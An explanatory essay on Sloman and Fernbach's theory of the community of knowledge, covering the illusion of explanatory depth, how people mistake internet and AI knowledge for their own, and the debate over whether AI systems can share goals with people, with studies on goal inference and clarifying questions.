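# Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach on artificial intelligence and the community of knowledge

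## How knowledge is spread across people, according to Sloman and Fernbach

Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach's *The Knowledge Illusion* (2017) is a popular cognitive science book about how little individuals understand of the world and how they manage so well regardless. Sloman is a professor at Brown University, and Fernbach is a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder's business school. They argue that human intelligence lies in communities rather than in individuals. In their view, most of what people need to know in order to act sits in a "community of knowledge," meaning the people and things whose knowledge they rely on. In a chapter on technology, they conclude that machines are tools and not full members of such a community, because machines cannot share goals with people. They base that conclusion on a theory of how people think together, which starts from an experiment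 on how well people understand zippers and toilets.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leon Rozenblit and Frank Keil published studies on how well people think they understand ordinary things. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the subject, describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 7 meant a perfectly detailed mental blueprint and a 1 meant little more than a vague image. Participants then rated how well they understood the way 48 items work, including a zipper and a can opener. Finally, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four items.

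Participants then rated again how much they had known at the outset. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) describes three of these later ratings. Participants gave the first after trying to provide an explanation, the second after attempting a diagnostic question that requires a grasp of the mechanism, and the third after reading a short expert explanation.

Sloman says in an interview with the journalist Gareth Cook that the first ratings averaged around the middle of the scale (Cook, in *You Do Not Think Alone*). According to Ylikoski, they fell strongly at each re-rating, and many participants were shocked at their own ignorance. Keil (2010) writes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people asked to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components.

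People judged fairly accurately how well they knew facts (national capitals), stories (movie plots) and procedures (how to cook pasta), but they greatly overestimated how well they understood causal mechanisms. General overconfidence would not produce this pattern. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same overestimation for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Sloman reports that he and his colleagues have found it many times, for political policies as well as objects.

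The reason for the drop in ratings is less settled. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2023) reports that after people try to explain a zipper, they also lower their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. The drop therefore can't come only from discovering specific gaps in their knowledge of zippers. People seem to revise a more general estimate of how much they understand, or perhaps of what the rating scale requires. The high first ratings may also have a different explanation. "How does this work?" is ambiguous, and someone who asks it about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how short-range radio waves behave. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) develops the idea that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. If so, the first ratings partly reflect real knowledge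 of how to use the device.

### Why other people's knowledge feels like one's own

Rozenblit and Keil's own list of likely causes, which Ylikoski summarizes, has little to do with other people. When an object's parts are visible, people may mistake what they could learn by looking at it for what they already know. Understanding the top level (the brakes stop the car) can feel like understanding the levels below it, such as the brake lines and brake pads. People have trouble testing themselves because they don't know in advance what a finished explanation would look like. They also seldom give explanations, so they have few past failures to learn from.

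Sloman and Fernbach add a social cause, from which the book takes its title. People fail to distinguish the knowledge in their own heads from knowledge they can get elsewhere. They describe this as the reverse of the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what one knows oneself. For example, someone who taps out a tune on a table is surprised when nobody recognizes it, because the tapper can hear the melody in their head. In the knowledge illusion, people think they know things that only others know.

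The zipper experiment alone doesn't show this, since all of the causes above would produce the same result. Experiments that vary only what other people know provide better evidence. *Study reveals people's inflated senses of their own knowledge* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2017) describes one of Sloman's, in which participants read about a concept and were told how well experts understood it. They rated their own comprehension higher when told that experts had explained the concept. Confusion between using a thing and knowing its mechanism doesn't easily explain this result, because participants don't learn how to use anything by being told what experts understand.

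In *Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge*, Sloman, Patterson and Barbey (2021) describe a study in which experimenters told people that the word "Carimaeric" refers to stars whose size and brightness vary over time. The experimenters then asked how well "because it is Carimaeric" explains why a certain star varies in this way. This answer only repeats the definition, but people found it more satisfying if the label was established in a community. Mental health terms had a similar effect, even on mental health professionals. Sloman and colleagues also cite work in which access to the internet raised people's sense of understanding, even when they were unable to use it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a recent essay, suggests that access to answers from an AI may have the same effect.

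### The division of cognitive labor

Sloman and Fernbach argue that people get by despite knowing so little, and despite being unaware of it, because they divide cognitive labor, with different people holding different pieces of knowledge and doing different parts of the thinking. A shallow idea of how a toilet works is enough for nearly everyone, because plumbers exist and because other people, whose knowledge is just as superficial, don't expect more. Sloman tells Cook that people fail to track where knowledge is held because it usually makes no difference, as long as they can get it. The feeling of understanding may be useful even when it is wrong. In Ylikoski's account, Keil suggests that it works as a stopping signal, telling people they know enough to get on with things. Fully understanding everything one touches would take a huge amount of time and might be impossible anyway.

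Experts also rely on other people's knowledge outside their own specialty. Keil points out that most cognitive scientists who use functional magnetic resonance imaging, a method of measuring brain activity, have a very modest grasp of how the signals become results. A molecular biologist may have to trust specialists in X-ray crystallography, bioinformatics and organic chemistry to complete a single project, and each of those specialists trusts others in turn. This trust is selective, so neuroscientists don't consult astrologers about the brain, even sincere ones.

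Sloman and Fernbach acknowledge some drawbacks to relying on other people's knowledge. Those who never learn calculus miss what Newton saw. More seriously, people go through life unaware of how little they understand, and Sloman and Fernbach trace many of society's most pressing problems to this. Ylikoski raises a more specific worry about the claim that this division of labor is mostly harmless. A scientist who relies on another field has to judge people whose work the scientist understands only shallowly. The scientist's own feeling of understanding gives no access to what those people know, so the scientist has to rely on indirect signs such as reputation. Sloman and colleagues accept much of this in a 2021 account, where they write that relying on others is risky because one has to estimate what a source knows, how well it can pass that on, and whether its interests align with one's own.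 The same mechanism that lets people hold well-founded beliefs about the climate without knowing the evidence also lets communities believe nonsense. The division of labor is therefore harmless to the extent that people can tell good sources from bad ones.

### Sharing a goal

Besides the knowledge that other people happen to have, Sloman and Fernbach's theory covers what happens when people work on something together. This part relies on the concept of shared intentionality, which is the ability to attend to something and pursue a goal together, with each person knowing that the goal is shared.

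Sloman gives the example of a parent and a child building a sandcastle. Both want to build the same castle, and each understands that the other does too. They also share knowledge about the weather, the tides and the tools at hand. If one of them runs into a problem, the other might help. This help is probably best read as a sign that they share a goal and both know it, since Sloman says that helping requires an understanding that the goal is shared. He grants that animals that hunt in packs also pursue a collective goal, but denies that they pursue it together in the way the parent and child do.

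Adults do this constantly and hardly notice. A pedestrian about to cross the street thinks about what the oncoming driver is thinking, and often makes eye contact to check that they agree about who will go first.

The evidence that this ability is special to humans comes largely from comparisons of young children with chimpanzees, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello is the leading figure in this research. According to Sloman, experiments show that even young children share mental states in this way easily and often, while chimpanzees, the closest genetic relatives of humans, cannot. Sloman also repeats with approval a wider claim, which he credits to some cognitive anthropologists, that humans are the only cognitive systems that can collaborate in this way. The experiments with chimpanzees are not enough to support that claim, because they compare only two species of primate and don't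 test other cognitive systems.

### Collaboration and outsourcing

The 2017 book does not separate the two parts of the theory, reachable knowledge and shared goals. The 2021 paper, which Sloman wrote with the philosopher Richard Patterson and the psychologist Aron Barbey, separates them, as outsourcing and collaboration. Collaboration is thinking that people do jointly, in many contexts with mutual awareness of a joint intention. Outsourcing is relying on another person's knowledge, even if that person is absent, unknown or dead.

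Their main example of collaboration, taken from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, is a crew bringing a Navy ship into harbor. Several people watch for currents and other vessels and feed information into one changing picture of where the ship is, so no one person navigates the ship alone. Sloman and colleagues add that on a secret mission, perhaps only the leaders know the common goal, and the rest of the crew collaborate successfully by pursuing their own goals in ways that contribute to it. This loosens the sandcastle definition, because members of a collaborating group need not know what the group is trying to achieve. The change matters when considering whether a machine could be a member.

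Sloman and colleagues use the Polar Inuit as an example of outsourcing. An epidemic killed many of the tribe's older and more knowledgeable members, and the tribe lost the knowledge of how to make certain weapons, a type of kayak and parts of the snow houses. The survivors had used all of these things but could not work out how to build them, and had to fall back on worse ways of hunting, traveling and keeping warm. Sloman and colleagues stress that the users had drawn on the makers' knowledge without acquiring it, and had not been thinking jointly with them.

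People who outsource knowledge need some link to it, and Sloman and colleagues distinguish two kinds. An "epistemic pointer" is an awareness, conscious or not, of where the knowledge can be found. It can be precise (a particular manuscript of Einstein's) or so vague as to be nearly useless (some physics professor knows it). A person who has no idea where to look has a "placeholder", a bare assumption that the knowledge exists somewhere. Someone who pays an accountant to do their taxes has a pointer. Someone who says "they landed on the moon", with little idea of who "they" were, is closer to having a placeholder. Based on the evidence about people's ignorance, Sloman and colleagues suspect that the vast majority of the knowledge people use takes the form of placeholders, though nobody has measured the proportion.

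### Part of one's thinking, or only a source?

Sloman and colleagues give the example of a traveler who says, "I know how to get to Montreal." The traveler actually knows only how to get to the airport, and the crew knows how to get the plane from there to Montreal. Sloman and colleagues consider this a case of knowledge that depends on what others know, even though the crew never passes its knowledge on.

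Sloman and colleagues argue that people usually rely on what others know without learning it themselves. An airline passenger, for example, depends on the crew's knowledge of flying but doesn't need to learn to fly. They contrast this with what they regard as the standard assumption of the sciences that study cognition, that thinking happens in one head at a time and other people and books contribute only the information a person takes from them. Under that assumption, the crew is useful to the passenger but is not part of the passenger's thinking.

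They make the same point about language. A speaker who says that zirconium comes after yttrium in the periodic table may have forgotten what zirconium is, or never have known. The sentence is still true, and chemists have fixed its exact meaning. They also compare thinking to a car. People say the motor makes a car go, but the full propulsion system also includes the drive shaft, the fuel, the person who turns the key and the road. Sloman and Fernbach argue that an accurate description of how humans process information must likewise include other people.

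This works against the narrow version of the objection. If sources mattered only for the information they provide, it would be a mystery how people accomplish so much with so little in their heads. It is weaker against a more careful skeptic, who can say that the passenger knows, in an ordinary, private way, that planes fly to Montreal and how to board one, and that the crew's skill is a condition for the plan to succeed, much like good weather. The car comparison even helps the skeptic a little, because once the road counts as part of the propulsion system, it is hard to say what doesn't. Sloman and colleagues themselves allow that moving the boundary raises questions about who gets credit and who takes responsibility for what a person does. Where thinking stops seems at least partly a choice about how to use the word. On either description, people depend on others and tend to overlook it.

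## Why they see machines as tools and not as partners

Sloman and Fernbach apply their theory to machines in the chapter "Thinking with Technology", much of which also appeared in Nautilus as *The Perils of Letting Machines into the Hive Mind* (2017). They accept that people depend on machines for a great deal of what they know, but deny that people can work on a problem together with a machine as they can with each other.

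Sloman and Fernbach begin the chapter in *The Knowledge Illusion* with the history of tools. They quote Ian Tattersall, a curator emeritus at the American Museum of Natural History, who holds that "cognitive capacity and technology reinforced each other." As brains grew from one hominid species to the next, tools became more common and more sophisticated. Human ancestors went from sharp-edged rocks to fire, axes, nets, bows and eventually farming, and their culture and genes changed along the way. People still learn to use tools easily, and soon handle a hammer or a broom as comfortably as their own hands. This shared history doesn't show whether brains drove the development of tools or the reverse, but the argument rests only on the weaker point that people have always done part of their thinking with objects.

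Unlike older tools, digital tools are unpredictable to their users. A hammer either works or breaks, but a phone may do things its owner neither expects nor understands, such as collecting information about the owner. Sloman and Fernbach think that people have therefore begun to treat technology more like people, as full participants in the community of knowledge. They give the example of someone who plans a trip online, gets most of the ideas from web pages, and afterwards feels that the plan was all their own work.

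### The GPS example

Sloman and Fernbach think it is a mistake to see machines as partners. Their main example is GPS navigation, which in 2017 they counted among the most advanced forms of everyday artificial intelligence. A GPS device finds the best route, updates it for traffic and missed turns, and speaks the directions. But it doesn't take the long way round when the driver is visiting their parents and would rather be late, choose the road by the lake when the sunset is beautiful, or suggest staying at home when the traffic is terrible.

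The device falls short on each part of shared intentionality. It registers the car's position and the traffic jam ahead, but not that the driver is looking at the sky, so the two aren't attending to the same thing. It stores an address and computes a route, but it doesn't want to get there, and it keeps minimizing the travel time even if the driver decides that arriving late would be better. Shared intentionality also requires both sides to know that they share a goal, but Sloman and Fernbach say that people have no "common ground" with their machines except in the most primitive sense. A machine can offer a choice of goals A, B or C and respond to the answer, but the user has to make sure that it has the right goal.

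Sloman and Fernbach admit that engineers could program any one of the missing behaviors, such as a button for scenic routes. But drivers can want an odd route for any number of reasons, and a friend in the passenger seat can respond to one that nobody has thought of before. The friend works out what the driver is after, adopts that aim and suggests something new. The GPS device can help only if a designer foresaw the reason. So the strongest version of the claim is about taking the initiative in unforeseen situations, and adding more buttons doesn't refute it.

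Sloman and Fernbach conclude that a machine is a tool, more like a microwave oven than another human being. They say people don't collaborate with machines for the same reason they don't collaborate with sheep. The sheep comparison is more useful because sheep do want things, which shows that having goals is not enough to make something a collaborator. It would also have to adopt someone else's goal as its own, and both sides would have to know this.

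By 2017 nobody had built a machine that could share an intention. Sloman and Fernbach suspect this is because such a machine would have to be aware of what it knows and what others know, and nobody knows how to program awareness. They say that anyone who did would understand what it means to be conscious. This last step is weak, because a program could keep track of what its user knows, and adjust to it, without being conscious. People may well do this consciously, but that doesn't show that consciousness is necessary.

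### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

If people treat the internet as a member of their community, they should mistake its knowledge for their own, as they do with other people's knowledge. The most extensive evidence for this came out after the book, in *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021), which reported eight experiments with 1,917 people. Adrian Ward, a marketing professor at the University of Texas, had earlier worked with Sloman and Fernbach.

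*People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes all eight experiments. In the first, participants answered ten general knowledge questions, either on their own or with Google, and then rated their "cognitive self-esteem", meaning how good they thought they were at remembering and thinking. Google users got more answers right. They were also more confident in their ability to find information and, with less justification, in their own memory. In another experiment, Google users predicted that they would do better than the others on a second test without Google, but they did not.

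Ward then varied the way people searched. When participants had to write down an answer before searching, they were less confident than ordinary Google users and predicted lower scores. When Google's results took 25 seconds to appear, participants were no more confident than people who hadn't used Google. In the last experiment, some participants looked up answers on Google and others got a direct link to the relevant Wikipedia page. When Ward later asked where their answers had come from, the Google users made more mistakes than the Wikipedia group and more often credited their own memory.

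Sloman and Fernbach say in the chapter that people treat the internet like a person. They also say that people who have just used the internet can see how well they and the computer did together, but can't tell how much they contributed themselves. These results fit the second explanation better. Writing an answer down first gives people evidence of their own contribution, and it reduces the error. Wikipedia and Google's results both contain other people's knowledge, but people were better at remembering when they had got information from Wikipedia. The speed and ease of the search seem to matter more than any feeling that the machine is a partner.

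Searching the internet also makes people more confident about questions they haven't looked up, so self-credit for looked-up answers can't be the full explanation. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments in 2015, on which the book draws. They asked participants questions such as how a zipper works, and let only some of them use the internet. Those who had searched then felt more able to answer unrelated questions. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the effect can't come only from what they read. A likely cause is that searchers see a preview of the material in the list of results.

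People may also have only a vague idea of what a good explanation requires. Mattes and Pieschl tested this with 166 participants in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*. Participants judged their knowledge more accurately when the experimenters aligned the standards they were using.

Sloman and Fernbach ran two studies with Ward, which they describe without giving figures. In one, some participants searched the internet for answers to simple questions about finance, such as what a stock share is. All the participants then played an investment game in which this information was no help, and could bet on how well they would do. Those who had searched bet a lot more than those who hadn't, but played no better and ended up with less money. In the other study, doctors and nurses on Reddit said that patients who look up their symptoms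 online know little more than other patients but are highly confident. The second study is weaker evidence, since nobody tested the patients, and doctors may be more likely to remember the ones who argued with them.

### Whether language models have the same effect

Large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, make looking things up even easier. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven studies that don't quite support what Ward's results suggest, that these models would make the illusion worse. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran the studies with more than 10,000 participants. In most of them, participants learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from either a language model or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice to a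 friend.

The people who had used a language model put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, more generic and less factual. Readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used found it less helpful. The difference remained when both groups had seen the same facts, and when Melumad and Yun compared Google's AI summaries with its standard results. Adding web links to a chatbot's answers didn't help much, because participants who already had a summary weren't motivated to open them.

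This is shallower learning, which is different from the knowledge illusion. The participants who used a language model correctly felt that they had learned less, though they may still have overrated what they knew. Both groups had used the internet, and if web search inflates people's confidence, the web search group isn't a neutral baseline.

WBUR's *AI makes us overestimate our knowledge and performance* describes an experiment that comes closer to the illusion. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Those who used AI scored about three points higher than those who didn't, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. Almost all of them did this, whatever their level of skill, and people who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. The participants estimated how well they had done with the AI's help,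 whereas Ward asked people to predict how they would do without Google. So they misjudged how well they and the AI had done together, but this doesn't show whether they mistook the AI's knowledge for their own. Just over 12% of them saw the AI as a partner rather than a tool. If that is typical, overconfidence is much more common than the belief that AI is a partner, which Sloman and Fernbach warn about.

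Relying on a machine for knowledge doesn't always do harm. The 2026 paper *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* cites Sloman and Fernbach on pocket calculators. People may have become worse at mental arithmetic, but society understands arithmetic as well as before because calculators follow precise rules that anyone can look up. The paper argues that language models are different because they hide their sources and take over more complex work, though it calls the research on their effects new and preliminary.

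### The automation paradox and Air France 447

Sloman and Fernbach also worry about what happens when a reliable machine fails. In what they call the automation paradox, operators depend on an automated system more as it improves. The operators lose focus and stop contributing, which does no harm until something happens that the designers didn't foresee. Then the operators have to handle a new situation, and they aren't ready.

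Sloman and Fernbach call the crash of Air France Flight 447 a perfect example. The Airbus A330 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. It had stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to keep it in the air. Student pilots learn to recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but the copilot tried to bring it up. They also cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which concluded that pilots relied too much on automation and lacked basic manual flying skills.

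The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, gives a more detailed account in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with less protection against stalling. The copilot at the controls was surprised and pulled the nose up sharply. Within a minute the plane was outside the limits of safe flight. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The plane hit the sea less than three minutes later.

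Much of this supports Sloman and Fernbach. The copilots had no in-flight training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings. According to the BEA, the crew never understood that the plane was stalling, and probably never understood that they had "simply" lost their airspeed readings. An autopilot that nearly always works leaves pilots few chances to practice for such a situation.

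But BEA also found faults that have little to do with lost skills. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the cockpit displayed no clear message about it. Guidance bars on the displays kept disappearing and coming back, which may have led the pilots to believe they were doing the right thing. The stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even if the plane was still stalling. Airbus and Air France already knew about the icing problem and had started replacing the probes on a first aircraft the day before Flight 447 took off. The crash is a good example of the automation paradox, but calling it "perfect" is too strong.

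Sloman and Fernbach also blame such accidents on machines not sharing people's intentions. The missing message gives them some support, because a human colleague who noticed that the speeds disagreed would normally have said so. But a clearer display could also have alerted the pilots to the disagreement, without sharing anyone's intentions. The two copilots surely shared the goal of keeping the plane in the air, yet BEA describes their cooperation breaking down within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting.

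### Technology as a member of the community

In his 2017 interview with Cook, Sloman called technology "perhaps the most significant member of our community of knowledge," but said its role is different from that of humans because it doesn't share our intentionality. His comments on search engines suggest one way technology could be such a significant member without being a partner. When a search engine seems to respond like a human, he said, the cleverness belongs to the programmer who worked out what a good response would be. On this view, technology matters so much because it gives people access to what other people know.

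The distinction Sloman and his coauthors drew in 2021 between outsourcing and collaboration suggests another answer. People can outsource knowledge to a machine but can't collaborate with it, so technology could be the most significant member of the community for outsourcing even though it isn't a member for collaboration. Sloman didn't put it that way in 2017, but this interpretation removes the contradiction.

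It also makes the claim less striking, because most of the people in anyone's community of knowledge are people they only outsource to. A homeowner has no joint goal with the engineer who designed the toilet. Here a human expert and a machine play much the same role. The distinction between partners and tools is even less clear for sailors on a secret mission, whom the 2021 account counts as collaborators. They contribute to the mission without knowing its goal, as a radar set does, although they at least know that they are working with other people.

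Sloman could reply that what matters is what a member can do, even if it seldom has to do it. The homeowner doesn't know the toilet's designer, but they could talk through a problem that no manual covers and work out a solution together, which nobody could do with a search engine in 2017.

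## Can a machine share a goal with a person?

Sloman and Fernbach deny that machines can share goals with people, and their denial covers three different abilities. The first is inferring what a person wants, including what the person hasn't said. The second is keeping track of common ground, meaning what both sides know and know that the other knows, and repairing it after a misunderstanding. The third is holding a goal jointly, which means the machine has the goal itself and pursues it together with the person.

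These abilities do not always occur together. A con artist infers what a victim wants and carefully tracks what the victim believes, but the two share no goal. Two strangers with no common language can push a car out of a ditch together, although they have little common ground beyond the car. The GPS device in the book's example goes wrong mostly because it fails to infer what the driver wants, but the conclusion that machines are tools depends on the claim that they cannot share goals. A machine that infers what people want much better than a 2017 GPS device would undermine the example without refuting the conclusion.

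### Machines as thought partners

The most developed case for machines as partners is *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), by Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists. They set three requirements for what they call a "thought partner". The machine has to understand the person, including their goals, false beliefs and limited time and memory. The person has to be able to understand the machine. And both have to understand the world well enough to have common ground. Collins and colleagues thought the AI systems of 2024 met some of these requirements some of the time.

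They propose building this understanding in explicitly, because they doubt that training on ever more human text will produce it reliably. The machine would have a model of its user as someone who has goals and beliefs and acts sensibly in light of them. It could then reason backwards from what the user does to what the user wants, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

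Suppose a kitchen robot initially assigns equal probability to a cook making a cake or an omelette, and estimates that people take out flour 90% of the time when making a cake and 10% of the time when making an omelette. When the cook takes out flour, the probability of a cake rises from 50% to 90%, and the robot can heat the oven without being told. The robot can infer beliefs in the same way. A cook who looks for eggs in an empty fridge probably thinks there are some, so the robot can mention that there aren't.

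Collins and colleagues also draw on the Rational Speech Acts framework for their account of language. In this framework, a speaker chooses words by working out how the listener will interpret them, and the listener works out why the speaker chose those words. A program that does this keeps track of common ground without the awareness that Sloman and Fernbach thought it would need.

*Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, a 2026 follow-up paper by Collins, Wong and colleagues, comes closer to joint goals. They define collaboration as working jointly towards a shared goal, much as Sloman does. They describe a model called Bayesian Delegation, in which each member of a team infers which subtask the others are working on, so that nobody duplicates the work or gets in the way. They acknowledge that most of these models of communication choose from a fixed list of phrases,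 while real collaborators keep running into considerations that nobody listed beforehand. Real collaborators also invent vocabulary as they go, which the models mostly can't do.

A machine with a fixed list is more sophisticated than a GPS but has the same problem. Language models do better because a user can give an unusual reason in ordinary words and the model can respond to it. The 2024 paper suggests combining the two approaches by having a language model write the explicit model of the user and the situation when needed.

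This is a strong case that inferring goals and tracking common ground are engineering problems, but a much weaker case that forming joint goals is one. The three requirements don't include wanting anything, so a machine could meet them all and still be a tool that accommodates people without sharing their goals. The 2026 paper leaves open how far ideas about human partnership carry over to AI. In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician David Mumford (2026) more explicitly separates working with people and understanding their feelings from having feelings. He expects AI agents in businesses to collaborate and plan with people and to read their desires and emotions, "even though they have no emotions themselves."

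### Why others say there is no partner there

One objection starts from the idea that people come to mean something by their words by living among others who use the same words, act on them and hold each other to them. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) develops this idea from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him, because we don't share its way of life. A language model is an odder case because we can understand its sentences. We make sense of them within human practices that the model doesn't take part in. On this view, a model that writes "let's get this finished by Friday" hasn't committed itself to anything.

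The Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that large AI models are agents at all. In a passage from her essay "Stone Soup AI" quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), she calls them "cultural technologies" like writing, libraries and Wikipedia, which give people access to what other people have created. The political scientist Henry Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the same case in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) tells three stories about intelligence, involving a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child.

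A John Templeton Foundation report on one of her talks explains the first two. In the golem story, people make an artificial being and lose control of it. Gopnik thinks this is the wrong story for current AI. In the stone soup story, travelers claim to make soup from stones, and the villagers gradually add the carrots, onions and chicken that make it good. The villagers stand for the millions of people who labeled data, rated answers and wrote the text that models learn from.

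If Gopnik is right, asking whether a language model shares your goal is like asking whether a library does. But drawing on pooled human contributions doesn't by itself rule out sharing a goal. Sloman and Fernbach's theory is that people, too, get most of what they know from others, and nobody concludes that people can't share goals. Gopnik's separate test for what would change her mind is whether a system explores the real world on its own and revises its views based on what it finds. This is a good test of independent learning, but a rat would pass it, so it doesn't test for joint goals.

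The sociologist Harry Collins (not the Collins of the thought-partner papers) and the computer scientist Simon Thorne also place the intelligence in people. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare how scientists build knowledge with how language models gather it. They made up a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show, and got starkly different answers from a panel of models and a panel of humans. They expect models to catch up soon, but only by drawing on new human writing or through corrections that people put in by hand. Their argument is hard to refute, because they can treat a model's failure as a lack of intelligence and still credit its success to humans.

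Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn against reading a mind into fluent language, as people see faces in clouds. They point out that better conversation doesn't settle whether a model has a mind, since it may only strengthen the illusion. They offer a middle category, the "agentic tool", which pursues specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives remain grounded in human design and use. This fits a current AI agent far better than Sloman and Fernbach's comparison with a microwave oven. But it doesn't quite explain why the agent's goal isn't its own, since an accountant who gets the goal of a correct tax return from a client still has that goal.

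Michael Tomasello, whose research on children and chimpanzees lies behind the book's argument, suggests another way to think about what is missing. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) describes increasingly complex kinds of agency in the animals on the evolutionary line to humans. Humans then formed shared agencies, which they coordinate through language. Language models acquired language without going through the earlier stages. A skeptic could conclude that they have a means of coordination but nothing to coordinate. Tomasello presents the sequence as something AI developers could learn from, which suggests that he doesn't regard the gap as permanent.

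### Why the two sides talk past each other

Experts have disagreed about machine understanding for years. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023, *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*).

In *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review, Chen, Grimm and colleagues explain how people can agree on all the facts and still disagree like this. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. People who think understanding is an ability will prefer the look-up table, while those who think it depends on what is inside the system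 will prefer the formula, because it captures how distance depends on time. Others add requirements about the system's history or conscious experience.

The thought-partner papers are mostly about what a machine can do and what kind of internal model it has. *Asymmetric Communication* is about the machine's place in human life, which is closer to a requirement about its history. Experiments can show whether a machine infers goals and repairs misunderstandings. But if holding a goal also requires the right history or some kind of experience, these experiments cannot settle whether the machine holds one.

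### Experiments on intentions and misunderstandings

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test of common ground. In each pair, a director described pictures of objects that have no obvious names, and a matcher had to work out which picture the director meant. Humans and AI models that process both images and text played each role, in all four combinations. Each of the 89 pairs played four rounds and could talk back and forth.

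Repeating the rounds is important because human partners usually settle on short names, so that "the one that looks like a bent spoon with a hat" becomes "the spoon". Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy, efficiency and how far the partners' words overlapped. They found that the models could not produce and interpret descriptions interactively in a way that made communication smooth. This is evidence that the models have trouble establishing common ground. It is only weak evidence about whether they can infer a goal, since both partners knew the goal from the start.

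*PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) is a more recent test of whether agents ask about what they haven't been told. AI agents carried out computer tasks for simulated users who left out some of their requirements, mostly when they wanted information. On these information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. An agent that guesses correctly doesn't need to ask, so a low rate isn't always a failure, and the content of the questions is more informative. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

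An agent that asks about something the user has already said has failed to keep track of common ground, unless it is only confirming it. The simulated users also caused problems, because about 9% of their answers conflicted with the task. The agents scored 0.14 in those cases and 0.29 in the others. In one task, an agent sensibly asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. A good human assistant would probably have gone back and told the user that the website only had data for 2024.

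Research agents, which search the web and write reports, have a similar problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) reports that when a request leaves something out, these agents may answer a broader or different question than the user intended, usually without signaling that anything was missing. The user may not notice, because the answer comes with plenty of citations. This is a problem of inferring goals and also of common ground, because the user never learns what the agent assumed. The researchers tested only three agents, all with search steps they could inspect, and closed commercial systems may behave differently.

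Training can improve some of this. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers trained a model to ask questions about incomplete software requests before starting work. It performed about as well as GPT-5 (36.8%) while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Useful questions were about things users could observe, not internal details they wouldn't know. Choosing questions this way takes some account of what the user knows. However, the user was again simulated, and the model got only one round of questions.

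None of these experiments tests whether the machine holds a goal jointly with its partner. Psychologists look for this in young children by having an adult stop partway through a shared game and watching whether the child tries to bring the adult back in. An AI agent might well pass a version of that test. But developers train agents to finish tasks, so it would be hard to tell whether the agent was treating the task as a joint one or only needed the person's next input.

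### What Sloman has said about AI since 2017

Sloman has returned to AI several times, mostly to discuss reasoning rather than shared goals. He advises the Artificiality Institute and has appeared on its podcast, *Stay Human*, three times, first in 2021. According to the podcast's episode list, the December 2023 conversation was about language models and deliberative reasoning. *Steven Sloman* (Edwards and Edwards, 2026) describes the third conversation as being about his book on moral conviction.

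He also spoke at the institute's summit in October 2024. The Artificiality Institute's description of the talk, *Steve Sloman* (2025), includes the questions of what happens "when our collective knowledge includes a community of machines" and whether AI could construct an ideology that people would want to follow. The wording suggests that he was willing to consider machines as more than individual tools, but it is the institute's wording, and the description doesn't include his answers.

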